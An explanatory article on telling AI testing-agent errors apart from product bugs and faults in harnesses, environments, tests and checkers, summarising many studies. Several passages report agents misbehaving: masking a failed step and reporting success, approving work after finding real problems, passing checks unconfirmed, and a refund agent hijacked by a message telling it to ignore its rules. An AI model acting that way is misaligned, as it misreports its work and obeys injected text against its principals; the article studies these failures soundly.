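# Agent error or product bug: attributing failed AI agent runs and labelling the unclear cases

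## A failed run and the parts that can cause it

A software testing agent is an AI system that carries out a test written in plain language. It operates the program under test through the same screen a person would use, clicking, typing and reading what appears. It then returns a verdict of pass or fail. A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, chooses each action. Until recently, human testers and scripts that programmers wrote and maintained by hand did this work.

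A *failed run* is one attempt at a test that ends in a fail verdict or stops before the test finishes. Some failed runs expose a *product bug*, where the software doesn't do what it is supposed to do. Others come from *agent error*, where the agent misread the screen, planned badly, clicked in the wrong place or misjudged the result. Both can leave the same trace, such as a click followed by a screen that did not change. Failure attribution means telling the two apart, which is harder because several other things can break too.

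### One short test, step by step

Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, use a test with five lines. It checks that a visitor to a French university's website can find news about a project called ARTEMIS:

1. Open the English home page.
2. Click on "European University".
3. Click on "ALL NEWS".
4. Check that the page has links.
5. Check that some of those links contain the term ARTEMIS.

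If the test machine has lost its network connection, the agent can't open the page and the run fails, although neither the website nor the agent caused the failure. This is an *environment fault*, a failure in something surrounding the product, such as the network, an account, the test data or a device.

At line 2, "European University" may appear in both the menu and the body of the page, and the instruction doesn't specify which one to click. The agent might pick the wrong one, click slightly beside the right one, or click the right one and find that the link is dead. Only the dead link is a product bug, but the screen looks the same when the agent's click narrowly misses the link. At line 3, the website's editors may have renamed "ALL NEWS" since someone wrote the test. That would be a *task defect*, a fault in the test itself.

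Almost any page satisfies line 4, even a wrong one, so an agent that went wrong earlier continues to line 5. There, the ARTEMIS story may have moved to the second page of the archive as newer stories were added, or the link may be below the visible part of the page and the agent never scrolls down. In both cases the website works properly, but the verdict is fail.

So a mistake at line 2 may become visible only at line 5, with nothing to show where it began. Salva and Taguelmimt add two checks around every click, one for whether the click changed the screen and one for whether the page now contains what the next step needs. If either check fails, the run ends as "inconclusive" instead of "fail". This keeps many agent errors out of the bug reports. But the dead link also ends up as "inconclusive", because clicking it changes nothing on the screen, and someone still has to sort through the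 inconclusive runs.

### Six parts, and two settings

The model chooses the actions. The *harness* is the code around it that gives the model its tools, passes it observations and ends the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two as a unit, because any evaluation of an agent tests both.

The harness can greatly affect an agent's results. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 defects in 20 web applications and had agents look for them. Claude Opus 5.5 found 42.1% of the defects in a simple harness and 72.6% in Claude Code, a commercial harness. It triggered most of the defects it reached in both harnesses. The harnesses differed more in how often it recognised a triggered defect as wrong behaviour, which was 61.5% of the time in the simple harness and 87.3% in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, did no better in Claude Code than in the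 simple harness.

Some failures occur only when the model and the harness both contribute. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 bug reports from four agent projects. In 255 of them, the bug appeared only when the model gave a particular response and the harness handled it badly. In one case, the harness of the coding agent Codex condensed a long session into a summary that left out the edits already made, and the model began planning from scratch. Users often asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers sometimes blamed the model.

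The remaining parts are the product, the test instruction, the environment and the checker. *Analyzing failures*, a guide from the testing vendor AskUI, shows that a vague instruction can cause a false failure or a false pass. If the only expected result of clicking Login is that the user is logged in, the agent has to guess what a logged-in screen looks like, and it may fail a login that worked. If a step is to click Save, with no check that the record appeared, a broken save can pass.

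Environment faults are common enough that AskUI gives them their own status, "BROKEN", separate from "FAILED". Slack's *Agentic Testing* describes more than 200 runs on the company's messaging product. When the agent controlled the browser through typed commands, 12 to 20% of runs failed, mostly because of sign-in errors, timeouts and unstable sessions.

The *checker* is the script, model or person that decides whether a run passed. In the ARTEMIS test the agent checks its own work. Elsewhere a separate program does it, and that program can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes eight checks for finding such bugs. It tested them by planting 21 variants of defective scoring code in each of three task domains, and the checks caught 56 of the 63 combinations.

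The purpose of a run determines which part to suspect first when it fails. The first suspect is the product when an agent is testing a product and judging whether it works, and the agent when a benchmark is testing an agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a checker, and is run on the assumption that the surrounding software works. The checker should test the result rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The serious mistake in a benchmark is a *wrongly failed run*, in which the agent completed the task but the checker rejected the result.

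Agents need opposite habits for ordinary benchmarks and for software testing. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent on an ordinary benchmark assumes the software works, so it treats anything unexpected as its own mistake and tries again. A testing agent with that habit misses bugs. The two settings overlap in some benchmarks for coding agents, which use a testing agent to try out the finished application. Any error by the tester then counts against the agent that wrote the code.

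### Why a script fails differently

Salva and Taguelmimt also give the ARTEMIS test as a script for Selenium, a tool that controls a browser from code. The script finds the first link as the fifth item in a menu list. If the editors insert an item above it, the script will click the wrong link on every run until a programmer fixes it. Anyone can reproduce this failure and trace it to a line of code.

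An agent reads the label and would probably cope with the new menu item, but its runs are less repeatable. In Slack's runs, only about 20% followed exactly the same sequence of actions, even though the instructions had not changed. After a failed run, a second attempt on the same software may therefore pass.

Agents can still fail less often than scripts. With a more tightly integrated browser tool, Slack's agents failed none of the runs of a short test and about 12% of the runs of a longer one. AI-written scripts for the same tests failed about 8% and 48% of the time. Each setup had only 20 runs per test, so these percentages are rough.

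A script that cannot press a button stops there, but an agent may find another way to reach the goal and report success without mentioning the button. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal-oriented masking.

### The oracle problem

You can't call a behaviour a bug without knowing what the correct behaviour would be. Testers call the source of that knowledge an *oracle*, and the difficulty of getting a reliable one the *oracle problem*. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly answers no for 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but the tester has to get that rule from somewhere. Most software has no rule that simple. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define *ground truth*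 as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody has one except in trivial cases. A crash is an obvious fault under almost any specification. For subtler faults, where documents and earlier versions give no answer, the last resort is a person's judgement. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption of a single true oracle, because one engineer's may not match another's. AI models have made verdicts easier to get but haven't solved this problem. In just over half of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle works without any specification, so a tester has little to cite when a developer disputes the result.

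In one test from *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to write a comment on a marketplace listing and then click "Cancel", but the page has no Cancel button. The missing button is a product bug if the designers intended to include one; otherwise, the test is wrong. Nothing on the screen shows what they intended, so a workable rule for assigning fault has to specify which document or person settles the question.

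### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose ground truth is available and an agent runs 100 tests, 10 of them on defective features. It fails 9 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 tests on sound features.

| | Agent says fail | Agent says pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective feature | 9 | 1 (missed bug) | 10 |
| Sound feature | 18 (false alarms) | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

A *false alarm* is a reported product bug where the product behaved as required. A *missed bug* is a real one that the run passed over or explained away. Three rates summarise the table:

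- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of defective features that the agent catches: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound features that it passes: 72 of 90, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of its alarms that are real: 9 of 27, or 33%.

An agent that is right about 90% of the bugs and 80% of everything else still raises two false alarms for every true one. The reason is that sound features outnumber defective ones nine to one, so a modest error rate among them yields more alarms than the bugs can. If *p* is the share of tests on defective features, then

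precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

For the same agent, precision rises to 82% if half the features are defective and drops to about 4% if one in a hundred is. To reach 90% precision in the original example, the agent could raise only one false alarm in 90 sound tests, a specificity of almost 99%.

*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Its tool generated tests for three code libraries used to build AI agents, and two developers examined 1,000 that failed, finding 28 genuine bugs. Treating every failure as a bug would have given a precision of 2.8%. GPT-5-mini, judging from the test code and the error message, caught about 95% of the bugs and wrongly flagged 19% of the other failures. Those rates are close to the invented agent's, but the bugs were rarer, so precision was 12%. The stronger GPT-5.2 wrongly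 flagged only about 4%, but its precision was still only 29%, and it missed four bugs in ten.

The figure of 28 depends on the definition of a bug. Long and colleagues did not count poor handling of undefined inputs or confusing design as bugs. A team that did would find more bugs in the same 1,000 failures, and every precision figure would change.

Fail verdicts are less precise when bugs are rare, but benchmarks can hide this because their builders include many tests that should fail. Chevrot and colleagues used 113 tests, of which 51 should fail. Their better agent, running on GPT-4o, had a recall of 88% and a specificity of 57%, giving a precision of about 63%. If only one test in ten should fail, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 19%. The abstract reports "94% specificity" for the agent, but the results show that this figure is sensitivity, reached with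 a different model whose specificity was 47%. In about 11% of the correct fail verdicts, the agent had stopped at a different step from the human tester, so not all of these verdicts were correct for the right reason.

Measured precision can also be too low when the list of known bugs is incomplete. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested had a precision of 31.2% against the planted defects. They examined 20 of its unmatched reports and found that 11 described real defects that nobody had planted.

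### Who needs to know the cause

Developers who receive the reports lose time to each false alarm. In Long and colleagues' data, a developer who checked every failure would review about 36 of them to find one real bug. Filtering the failures with GPT-5.2 reduces that number to between three and four. An AI judge that could also read the documentation, search the source code and run experiments reduces it to 1.1, but missed more than a quarter of the bugs.

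People who compare agents have a different problem, since a faulty task or checker can make a capable agent look weak. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one checker rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed such errors and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Because they made both changes, it is unclear how much of the original shortfall came from the grading.

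An agent trained on mislabelled failures learns the wrong behaviour. Anthropic describes benchmark tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the checker required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. Training with this checker would reward models for ignoring instructions.

The same risk arises when one agent's bug reports go straight to another agent for repair. Anthropic built such a system, and in early runs the testing agent identified real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work. Wang and colleagues had more success. Their coding agent repaired 67 of the 69 defects that the tester had found, but they passed on only the reports that matched a planted defect. In ordinary use there is no list of planted defects to check against, so the coding agent would also receive the other two thirds of the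 reports, including some requests to repair software that already works.

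## What makes a failure the agent's error or the product's bug

A failure is the agent's error if a better operator would have passed the same test on the same software, and it is a product bug if the same agent would have passed had the software worked. This definition of fault depends on runs that never took place.

### The two-substitution test

We can repeat a failed run twice, replacing one part each time and keeping everything else the same. In the first repeat, a competent operator replaces the agent and carries out the same test on the same build of the product. In the second, the original agent carries out the test on a build that meets the product's requirements. A replacement *rescues* the run if the run now passes.

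| Competent operator, same product | Same agent, conforming product | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Agent error |
| Fails | Passes | Product bug |
| Passes | Passes | Shared cause |
| Fails | Fails | Two separate faults, or a fault in the task, environment or checker |

Suppose an agent is testing an online shop. It has to move a delivery to 14 May, click Save and check that a confirmation message appears. If the agent picks 15 May by mistake, the failure is agent error, because a competent operator would pass and a better build wouldn't help. If the Save button does nothing, the failure is a product bug, because a competent operator would fail too and the agent would pass once the button worked.

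A failure has a shared cause only if both the agent and the product have a weakness. Suppose the shop's confirmation message is required to stay on screen for five seconds, but it disappears after one, and the agent takes its next screenshot after two. The run would succeed if a person watching the screen replaced the agent, because they would see the message, or if the message stayed up for the full five seconds, because the agent would then see it.

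If the agent picks the wrong date, 15 May, and the Save button is also broken, neither replacement alone makes the run pass, because each removes only one of the two faults. Neither replacement works if someone has deleted the order from the test account, which is an environment fault. Making both replacements at once separates the two cases, because the run with the wrong date and the broken button then passes, while the run with the missing order still fails.

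Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so a single pass after replacing a part is weak evidence that the part caused the failure. An agent that passes nine times in ten on a bug-free build may fail once and then pass on the second attempt, whichever part the tester replaced. A replacement therefore rescues a run only if it clearly raises the chance of passing. Shah (2026) applies this test to the steps of a run in *Causal Agent Replay*, comparing outcomes over many reruns.

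When neither a better agent nor a better product would have prevented a failure, people and agents often overlook the checker. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written entirely by AI, and 12 of the project's defects were in the checking code. One screen recorder assumed frames of 320 × 200 pixels when the emulator produced 640 × 400, and the agent first blamed a faulty file read. Neither a better operating system nor a better agent using the same recorder would have corrected the recording.

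### Dividing a failure between two causes

English and American courts use a similar test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they mainly ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. The test fails when two wrongdoers each do enough to cause the harm, because removing either act alone would not have prevented it. Courts still hold both liable. The wrong date and the dead Save button should be treated the same way. Neither replacement alone rescues the run, but both faults are real and need fixing.

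*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended directly on that cause. With the vanishing message, the failure already depends on both the agent and the product, so *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. With the wrong date and the dead button, someone would have to fix one fault before the result depended on the other, so *N* is 1 and each has a responsibility of ½.

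Shah divides failures among steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each cause adds across all combinations of the others. In the shop example, this gives the agent and the product ½ each in both cases, so unlike Halpern's measure, it doesn't distinguish a shared cause from two separate faults. But the shares add up to the whole effect, so a team can total its failures without counting any twice. A simpler option is to allow several labels per run, as *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) does because one mistake often has several root causes.

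### Who counts as a competent operator

The operator who replaces the agent has to follow the written steps, even if they know another way to reach the goal. Suppose the Save button doesn't work, but an expert knows that pressing Enter also saves the order. If the expert uses that workaround, replacing the agent makes the run succeed, and an ordinary product bug is wrongly labelled a shared cause.

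The test's result also depends on what the operator can see. A person watches the live screen, while an agent gets only what its harness passes on. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined 40 open-source applications in which agents operate graphical interfaces, and 58% of them relied on screenshots alone. When the tools fail to keep up with the interface, the agent acts on outdated information. Putting a person at an ordinary screen replaces both the model and the harness, so the test counts such a failure as agent error. That is enough to decide whether to send the shop's developers a bug report. A team trying to improve the agent would have to replace only the model, by having the person work from the same screenshots with the same tools.

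Competent people also work in different ways. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 records of agents working in teams. They disagreed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's opening example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they find the mistake at different steps.

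Whether a failure is the agent's error or the product's bug can depend on whether we compare the agent with an expert or an ordinary user. Suppose two buttons look so alike that many customers press the wrong one, and the agent does too. An expert would press the right one, so by that standard the agent made an error. An ordinary user would make the same mistake as the agent, which points to a design fault. Gao and colleagues include such faults among the 26 defects in their benchmark and describe them as flaws in a whole sequence of interactions, usually with no single faulty component.

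The standard has to be even more specific for users of assistive technology. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) tests websites through a screen reader, software that reads an interface aloud. It counts a failure as an accessibility error only if the site's behaviour, as a screen-reader user would experience it, explains the failure better than an agent mistake or a harness problem does. The distinction matters because agents are poor stand-ins for screen-reader users. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), an agent ran with a screen reader switched on but couldn't use its spoken feedback, and often mistimed its actions around dialogs. Someone who uses a screen reader every day might have had no trouble on the same pages.

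### What counts as meeting the requirements

Replacing the product requires a specification, and often nobody has written one. Labellers then have to infer what the product should do from other evidence. Long and colleagues found a case in LlamaIndex, a library for building AI agents, where storing the same fact twice created a duplicate. The documentation was ambiguous about duplicates, but the code contained a check for them. The check never worked because it compared values of two Python types that are never equal. It was still good evidence that the developers meant to prevent duplicates, and they fixed it promptly after receiving the report.

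A written specification can also be wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that checking software against a wrong specification only confirms the wrong thing. If someone typed "one second" instead of "five seconds" into the shop's requirements, the vanishing message conforms to them. Replacing the product with a conforming build would change nothing, so the test would find no product bug.

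The conforming build should differ from the real one only in the suspected fault. If the repaired shop also has a larger calendar, an agent that misclicked on the small one may now select the right date, and its original failure will be wrongly labelled a product bug.

A single run can produce any of the four results, depending on the choice of operator and requirements. Suppose the agent uses the shop through a screen reader and fails to apply a discount code because the Apply button is a picture with no text for the screen reader to announce. The agent would have found the button if it had a text label.

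| Competent operator | Requirements include text labels | Requirements do not include them |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted person with a mouse | Shared cause | Agent error |
| Experienced screen-reader user | Product bug | Task defect |

The last result is a task defect because the test depends on a way of using the shop that the shop never had to support.

This table is also the best argument against the definition. The run is the same in every cell, so the label seems to depend on which standards someone chose, and the two replacements only make that choice look like a measurement.

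Halpern accepts a similar point about causation in general. He holds that one thing causes another only relative to a model of the situation, and that two reasonable models can give different answers. He regards this as an advantage because it moves the dispute to "the right arena", which is the question of which model represents the world better. Two labellers who disagree about the discount button may agree about everything that happened in the run and disagree only about whether the shop has to work with a screen reader. They can settle that by asking the shop's owner, but not by looking at more screenshots.

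The reply correctly identifies where judgement is needed, but it doesn't supply the standard. A labeller who picks the standard after seeing the failure can still reach any verdict. Teams can limit this by writing down the operator and the source of requirements before they start labelling.

### Cause and responsibility

Knowing what caused a failure doesn't settle who should fix it. For example, when an agent clicks the wrong button, AskUI tells the test's author to rewrite the step with the button's exact label and position. The agent made the error, but the fix goes into the test because that is the part the customer can change.

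What caused a failure and where to fix it are separate questions, and the difference is clearest when the model and the harness both contributed. Chen and colleagues traced 255 bugs to both. In 168 of these, users had written a fix for the harness or complained about it. Of the 255, developers accepted a harness fix for 62, attributed 39 to the model, responded to 116 without settling where the repair belonged, and did not respond to the other 38.

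One of these disputes began when the coding agent Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". They agreed on what had happened and disagreed only about whether to change the harness or the model.

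Blame also depends on what someone could have known. In Halpern's example, a doctor's treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame if nobody could have expected the side effect. The law may consider what the doctor *should* have known. By the same reasoning, an agent is less to blame for a wrong verdict on a login screen if the test's author never described what a successful login looks like.

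### The first mistake and the last symptom

Replacing the whole agent can show that it caused the failure, but not at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would turn the failed run into a success. If a run contains several, they choose the earliest.

The decisive error can come well before the failure shows. In the ARTEMIS test, for example, a wrong click at line 2 shows up only at line 5. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls the later point the *final failure symptom*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause".

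Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and then calls the refund function. The call causes the damage, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision.

In software testing, attributing a failure to the last visible error can shift blame between the agent and the product. If Save fails without any message at step 3, the agent may spend the next ten steps looking for the unsaved order and finally click something irrelevant. That click is the last visible error, but the failure began with a product bug.

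Choosing the earliest decisive error is a convention that depends on what we assume happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions also change "to ensure correctness", so an early slip can count as decisive even if the real agent would have made a worse mistake later. Shah lets the same fallible agent continue and chooses the *latest* step at which a new decision still rescues the run. The two rules can pick different steps when a run has a small early slip and a fatal mistake later.

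Liao and colleagues add rules for cases where any one of several corrections would have saved the run. For example, they distinguish the agent that wrote a bad plan from the one that carried it out. Such a rule assigns responsibility, because the corrections alone don't identify a single cause.

All these definitions depend on what would have happened if something had been changed, but labellers often read only the record of the failed run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished record can't separate a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. Liao and colleagues' own method has this weakness, since a model judges what each correction would have done and nobody reruns the task. A label made this way is a prediction of the two-substitution test's result, and it may be wrong.

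### One failure under five schemes

Testing teams rarely label failures with the four results above. They use their tools' categories, most of which support practical decisions.

The simplest schemes separate bugs from everything else. Mozilla's *Bug Types* labels crashes and other faults "defect" and requests for new features "enhancement". Engineers handle the reports labelled "defect", and product managers handle those labelled "enhancement".

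QA.tech's *Why did this run error?* divides runs that end in an error into agent problems, errors in QA.tech's own platform, and external factors, such as a product that is down or returns an unexpected error. AskUI has separate "FAILED" and "BROKEN" statuses, but none specifically for agent error. "FAILED" covers both a misbehaving product and a test that misled the agent. ReportPortal's *Investigation of failure*, written for users of a test-reporting tool, lists the labels "product bug", "automation bug", "system issue", "no defect" and "to investigate".

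Long and colleagues use six categories. Three count as genuine bugs:

- internal errors in the code;
- behaviour that contradicts the documentation;
- loss or corruption of data, even where the code does what its programmer intended.

The other three do not:

- errors on inputs that the documentation doesn't define (robustness);
- correct but confusing design (usability);
- misuse by the test itself.

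Their tool found 40 new bugs: 15 internal errors, 10 contradictions of the documentation and 15 data problems. They accept that robustness and usability problems are worth improving, but exclude them because they are so common in software libraries that they would swamp the other findings. This is a decision about what deserves a developer's attention, and Gao and colleagues decided differently when they included design faults in their benchmark.

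Suppose the agent has to enter a phone number in the shop. It types the number with spaces, and the shop crashes with a server error that ends the run. The documentation doesn't specify a format.

| Scheme | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Defect | Crashes are defects |
| QA.tech | External factor | The product returned an unexpected error |
| AskUI | FAILED | The product misbehaved and the infrastructure worked |
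| ReportPortal | System issue | Its own example of a system issue is an app crash |
| Long and colleagues | Robustness, so not a bug | The documentation doesn't define the input |

The two-substitution test doesn't give a definite answer here either. An operator who knows the shop would leave out the spaces and pass, but many customers would type them. Nobody specified whether a conforming build has to accept spaces. Counts from different schemes are therefore hard to compare. A month of "external factors" at QA.tech could mix crashes like this one with ordinary network outages.

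This failure also shows why a scheme needs an "unclear" class. If labellers must choose between bug and not a bug, the record won't show that a requirement was missing. Doubtful cases are common. The three experts who labelled failures for Zhang and colleagues were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels. Without an "unclear" class, a default rule decides the doubtful cases. For example, Long and colleagues' tool reports a bug only if four separate sessions of its AI judge all call it one, so most doubtful cases end up as non-bugs.

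ReportPortal's "to investigate" fills only part of this gap, because it means nobody has looked at the failure yet. A case that someone has examined but couldn't settle needs a different label. IBM's *Work Item Type* has "Works for Me" for defects that nobody can reproduce, but it closes the report as resolved, even though the cause could be an agent error, an environment fault or an intermittent product bug. An "unclear" label is more useful if it also records what is needed to settle the case, such as a decision from the shop's product manager about the phone number, or more runs for a failure that nobody can reproduce.

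## How testing agents confuse their own mistakes with defects

A testing agent is the first to label its own failed runs. When a click changes nothing on the screen, the agent has to decide whether it missed the button or the button is broken. It can raise a false alarm by reporting its own mistake as a defect, or miss a bug by mistaking a real defect for its own error or by working around the defect and continuing.

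### Wrong turns reported as bugs

In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) used AI agents to test a car's infotainment system, the dashboard touchscreen that controls music, settings and heating. They ran 30 scenarios on a physical unit outside the car. Each scenario is one sentence that says where to go, what to do there and what should happen.

ARIA splits every step among four agents, each with its own limited view:

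- The **Executor** sees the current screenshot and the scenario, and decides what to do next, as an ordinary user would.
- The **Translator** reads a list of the elements on the screen and picks the one the Executor means.
- The **Inspector** looks at a cropped image of that element and accepts or rejects it before ARIA touches it.
- The **Evaluator** compares the screenshots from before and after the action. It decides whether the run should continue, has succeeded or has hit a fault.

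A run ends as an error, with no verdict on the product, if it reaches ten steps without finishing or the Translator repeatedly fails to identify a usable element. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played all four roles. The more capable Claude Opus 4.6 then reran every scenario that had ended as a bug or an error.

A single reviewer inspected all 30 scenarios by hand and judged 25 sound and five faulty. Three of the faults came from the climate control, which the team had switched off on purpose. The other two were a black screen and a language menu that offered no second language. ARIA's final results include all five, although one of the climate scenarios ended in an error on some runs but was still counted as found.

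ARIA also reported bugs in 8 of the 23 bug-free scenarios that reached a verdict. So only 5 of its 13 bug reports were real, a precision of 38.5%. Azevedo and colleagues traced four of the eight false alarms to the model, which took wrong routes through the menus or misread the screen. They traced the other four to the harness. It can't press and drag, for example, and it waits three seconds after each action before taking a screenshot, so a brief message may already be gone.

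Longer routes through the menus gave the agents more chances to go wrong. When Azevedo and colleagues ran six of the scenarios five times each, a check of the status bar passed every time. A check of a Wi-Fi setting deep in the menus produced one pass, two bug reports and two errors, although the setting worked properly. These results contradict the researchers' statement that repeated runs never gave conflicting verdicts.

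### How a shared history misleads the judge

To test whether the four roles helped, Azevedo and colleagues gave the same 30 scenarios to a single agent that did everything, with the same models and rerun procedure.

| | One agent, first pass | Four agents, first pass | One agent, final | Four agents, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound scenarios passed | 7 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Sound scenarios reported as bugs | 18 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
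| Sound scenarios ending in an error | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Real faults reported | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Real faults ending in an error | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 21.7% | 23.1% | 38.5% | 38.5% |

On the first pass, the single agent called 23 of the 30 scenarios faulty. It reported bugs in 72.0% of the sound scenarios for which it gave a verdict. This false-alarm rate was 52.6% for the four agents.

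The paper's explanation is that the single agent mistakes its own navigation trouble for a system failure. It acts and judges in the same conversation, so every wrong turn remains in the conversation when it assesses the next screen. For example, an agent looking for the seat settings might open three wrong menus and then tap "Vehicle", which opens correctly. Because the conversation now contains several failed attempts to find the seat settings, the agent could easily conclude that they are missing. In some runs, the agent carried out an action correctly, then misdescribed what it had done and concluded that the system had malfunctioned.

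ARIA's Evaluator doesn't receive that history, only a description of one action and the screenshots before and after it. If the action was to tap "Vehicle" and the vehicle menu opened, the Evaluator counts the step as correct, even if that was the wrong menu for the task. However, if the Executor mistakenly treats a menu as open, its next instruction won't make sense on the actual screen, and the Evaluator may mistake the result for a defect.

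The drop in the false-alarm rate from 72.0% to 52.6% overstates how much better the four agents judged the product. They passed only two more sound scenarios than the single agent. Most of the improvement came from six sound scenarios that ended in an error, which the false-alarm rate excludes. The paper counts this as a benefit because an error is easier to sort out than a false bug report. It also argues that those six scenarios would probably have become false alarms if the agents had been forced to give a verdict. But two of the five real faults also ended in errors on the first pass, while the single agent reported all five.

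After the reruns with Opus 4.6, the two designs scored the same. The single agent gained more from the reruns, which turned 8 of its 23 bug reports into passes, and the stronger model rarely contradicted its own actions. Separating the roles therefore mattered most with the weaker model. The design with separate roles also cost more, at about $139 for the whole experiment compared with $90 for the single agent.

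The tie depends partly on how the authors scored a reported bug when its rerun ended in an error. This happened four times with the four-agent design, and they kept the original bug verdict. When it happened twice with the single agent, they counted the runs as errors.

ARIA also never reruns a pass, so the rerun procedure can remove a false alarm but can't catch a bug that the first model misses. This did no harm here, because neither design passed a faulty scenario on the first attempt.

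### Bug reports about a product the tester never reached

A tester can also report bugs in a product it never managed to use. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three automated testers on five products that are themselves AI agents, such as email assistants and an HR chatbot. To test a product, the tester has to open it, type in a request and check what it does.

In the simplest approach, a language model wrote a complete test script in advance. Of the 71 bugs the scripts reported, 13 were real (18% precision). Half of the 58 false alarms came from tests in which the script failed to deliver its request to the product. On TaxyAI, a browser extension, the scripts delivered no requests in 16 tests but still reported 14 bugs. Ahmed and colleagues found that the scripts were reporting their own errors as defects.

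AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, made the opposite mistake. In one test, it correctly asked Open Interpreter, one of the tested products, to back up some files. Open Interpreter looked in the wrong folder and returned a "not found" error. AutoGPT then tried to copy the files itself, as if the backup were its own task. AutoGPT got its request through in only 11 of 99 tests. Human annotators found 11 bugs in those runs, and AutoGPT reported none of them.

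Ahmed and colleagues' own tool, SpecOps, uses separate agents to design the test, prepare the data, operate the product and judge the result. The operating agent only has to deliver the request and record what happens, so it has no reason to repair anything. Its typing tool checks that the text has appeared on the screen. If the agent forgot to select the input field, it finds out immediately, before its error can be mistaken for a defect in the product.

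SpecOps reported 164 real bugs and 15 false ones, and missed another 26 real bugs that appeared in its runs. Its precision of 92% is far above ARIA's, but precision depends on how common bugs are. The products SpecOps tested had almost two bugs per test, whereas only five of ARIA's 30 scenarios were faulty.

Ahmed and colleagues also simulated 20 environment faults, including lost internet connections and full disks. Each time, SpecOps retried, gave up and attributed the failure to the environment, without reporting a bug. The failing tool returned an error message that the agent could read each time. A fault with no message, such as an account with the wrong permissions, would be harder to recognise.

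### False alarms and unearned passes from the same agent

In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found agents that raised many false alarms and also missed many real bugs. They generated 100 web applications with an AI tool and had people write 1,750 checks for them, of which 448 fail. Ten models then received a short description of each application, wrote their own checklists and carried them out.

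None of the models reached an F1 score of 30%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. GPT-5.1 had the best score, 26.4%, with a precision of 25.8% and a recall of 33.3%. MiMo-V2-Flash had higher precision (34.8%) but lower recall (24.6%).

About 26% of the human-written checks fail, so a tester that marked checks as failed at random would also have a precision of about 26%. The comparison is rough, since the published scores appear to be averages over the applications. The scoring is also strict, because if several of an agent's checks match one human check, a single fail among them marks the whole item as failed. Even so, a precision this close to the base rate means the agents' fail verdicts carried little information.

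Kong and colleagues found that agents often mistook slow page updates for broken functions. They suggest that some models rarely wait for a page to finish loading, but their counts of how often each model waited don't explain the differences in precision. MiMo-V2-Flash had the highest precision and waited less than once per application, while GPT-5.2 waited about twice, more than any other model in their comparison, and had one of the lowest precision scores.

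The agents also tended to pass a check when they saw no clear sign of a fault, even if they hadn't confirmed that the feature worked. For example, an agent that submits a booking form and sees no error may record a pass without checking that the booking was made.

The agents missed some bugs because they never looked for them. Their checklists covered at most 66% of the human-written checks, and the benchmark scores any check left out as a pass. The agents did best at listing functions that the description mentioned, but they often left out unstated rules, such as that two people can't book the same room at the same time.

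When Kong and colleagues supplied the human-written checklist, Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 32.1% to 61.0% and its F1 from 21.9% to 49.2%. GPT-5.1's recall rose from 33.3% to 63.4%. Much of the apparent poor judgement therefore came from missing information about what the application should do. GPT-5.1 still missed more than a third of the defects when the checklist specified exactly what to check, so the rest came from failing to recognise faults.

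### Taking a real defect for a slip

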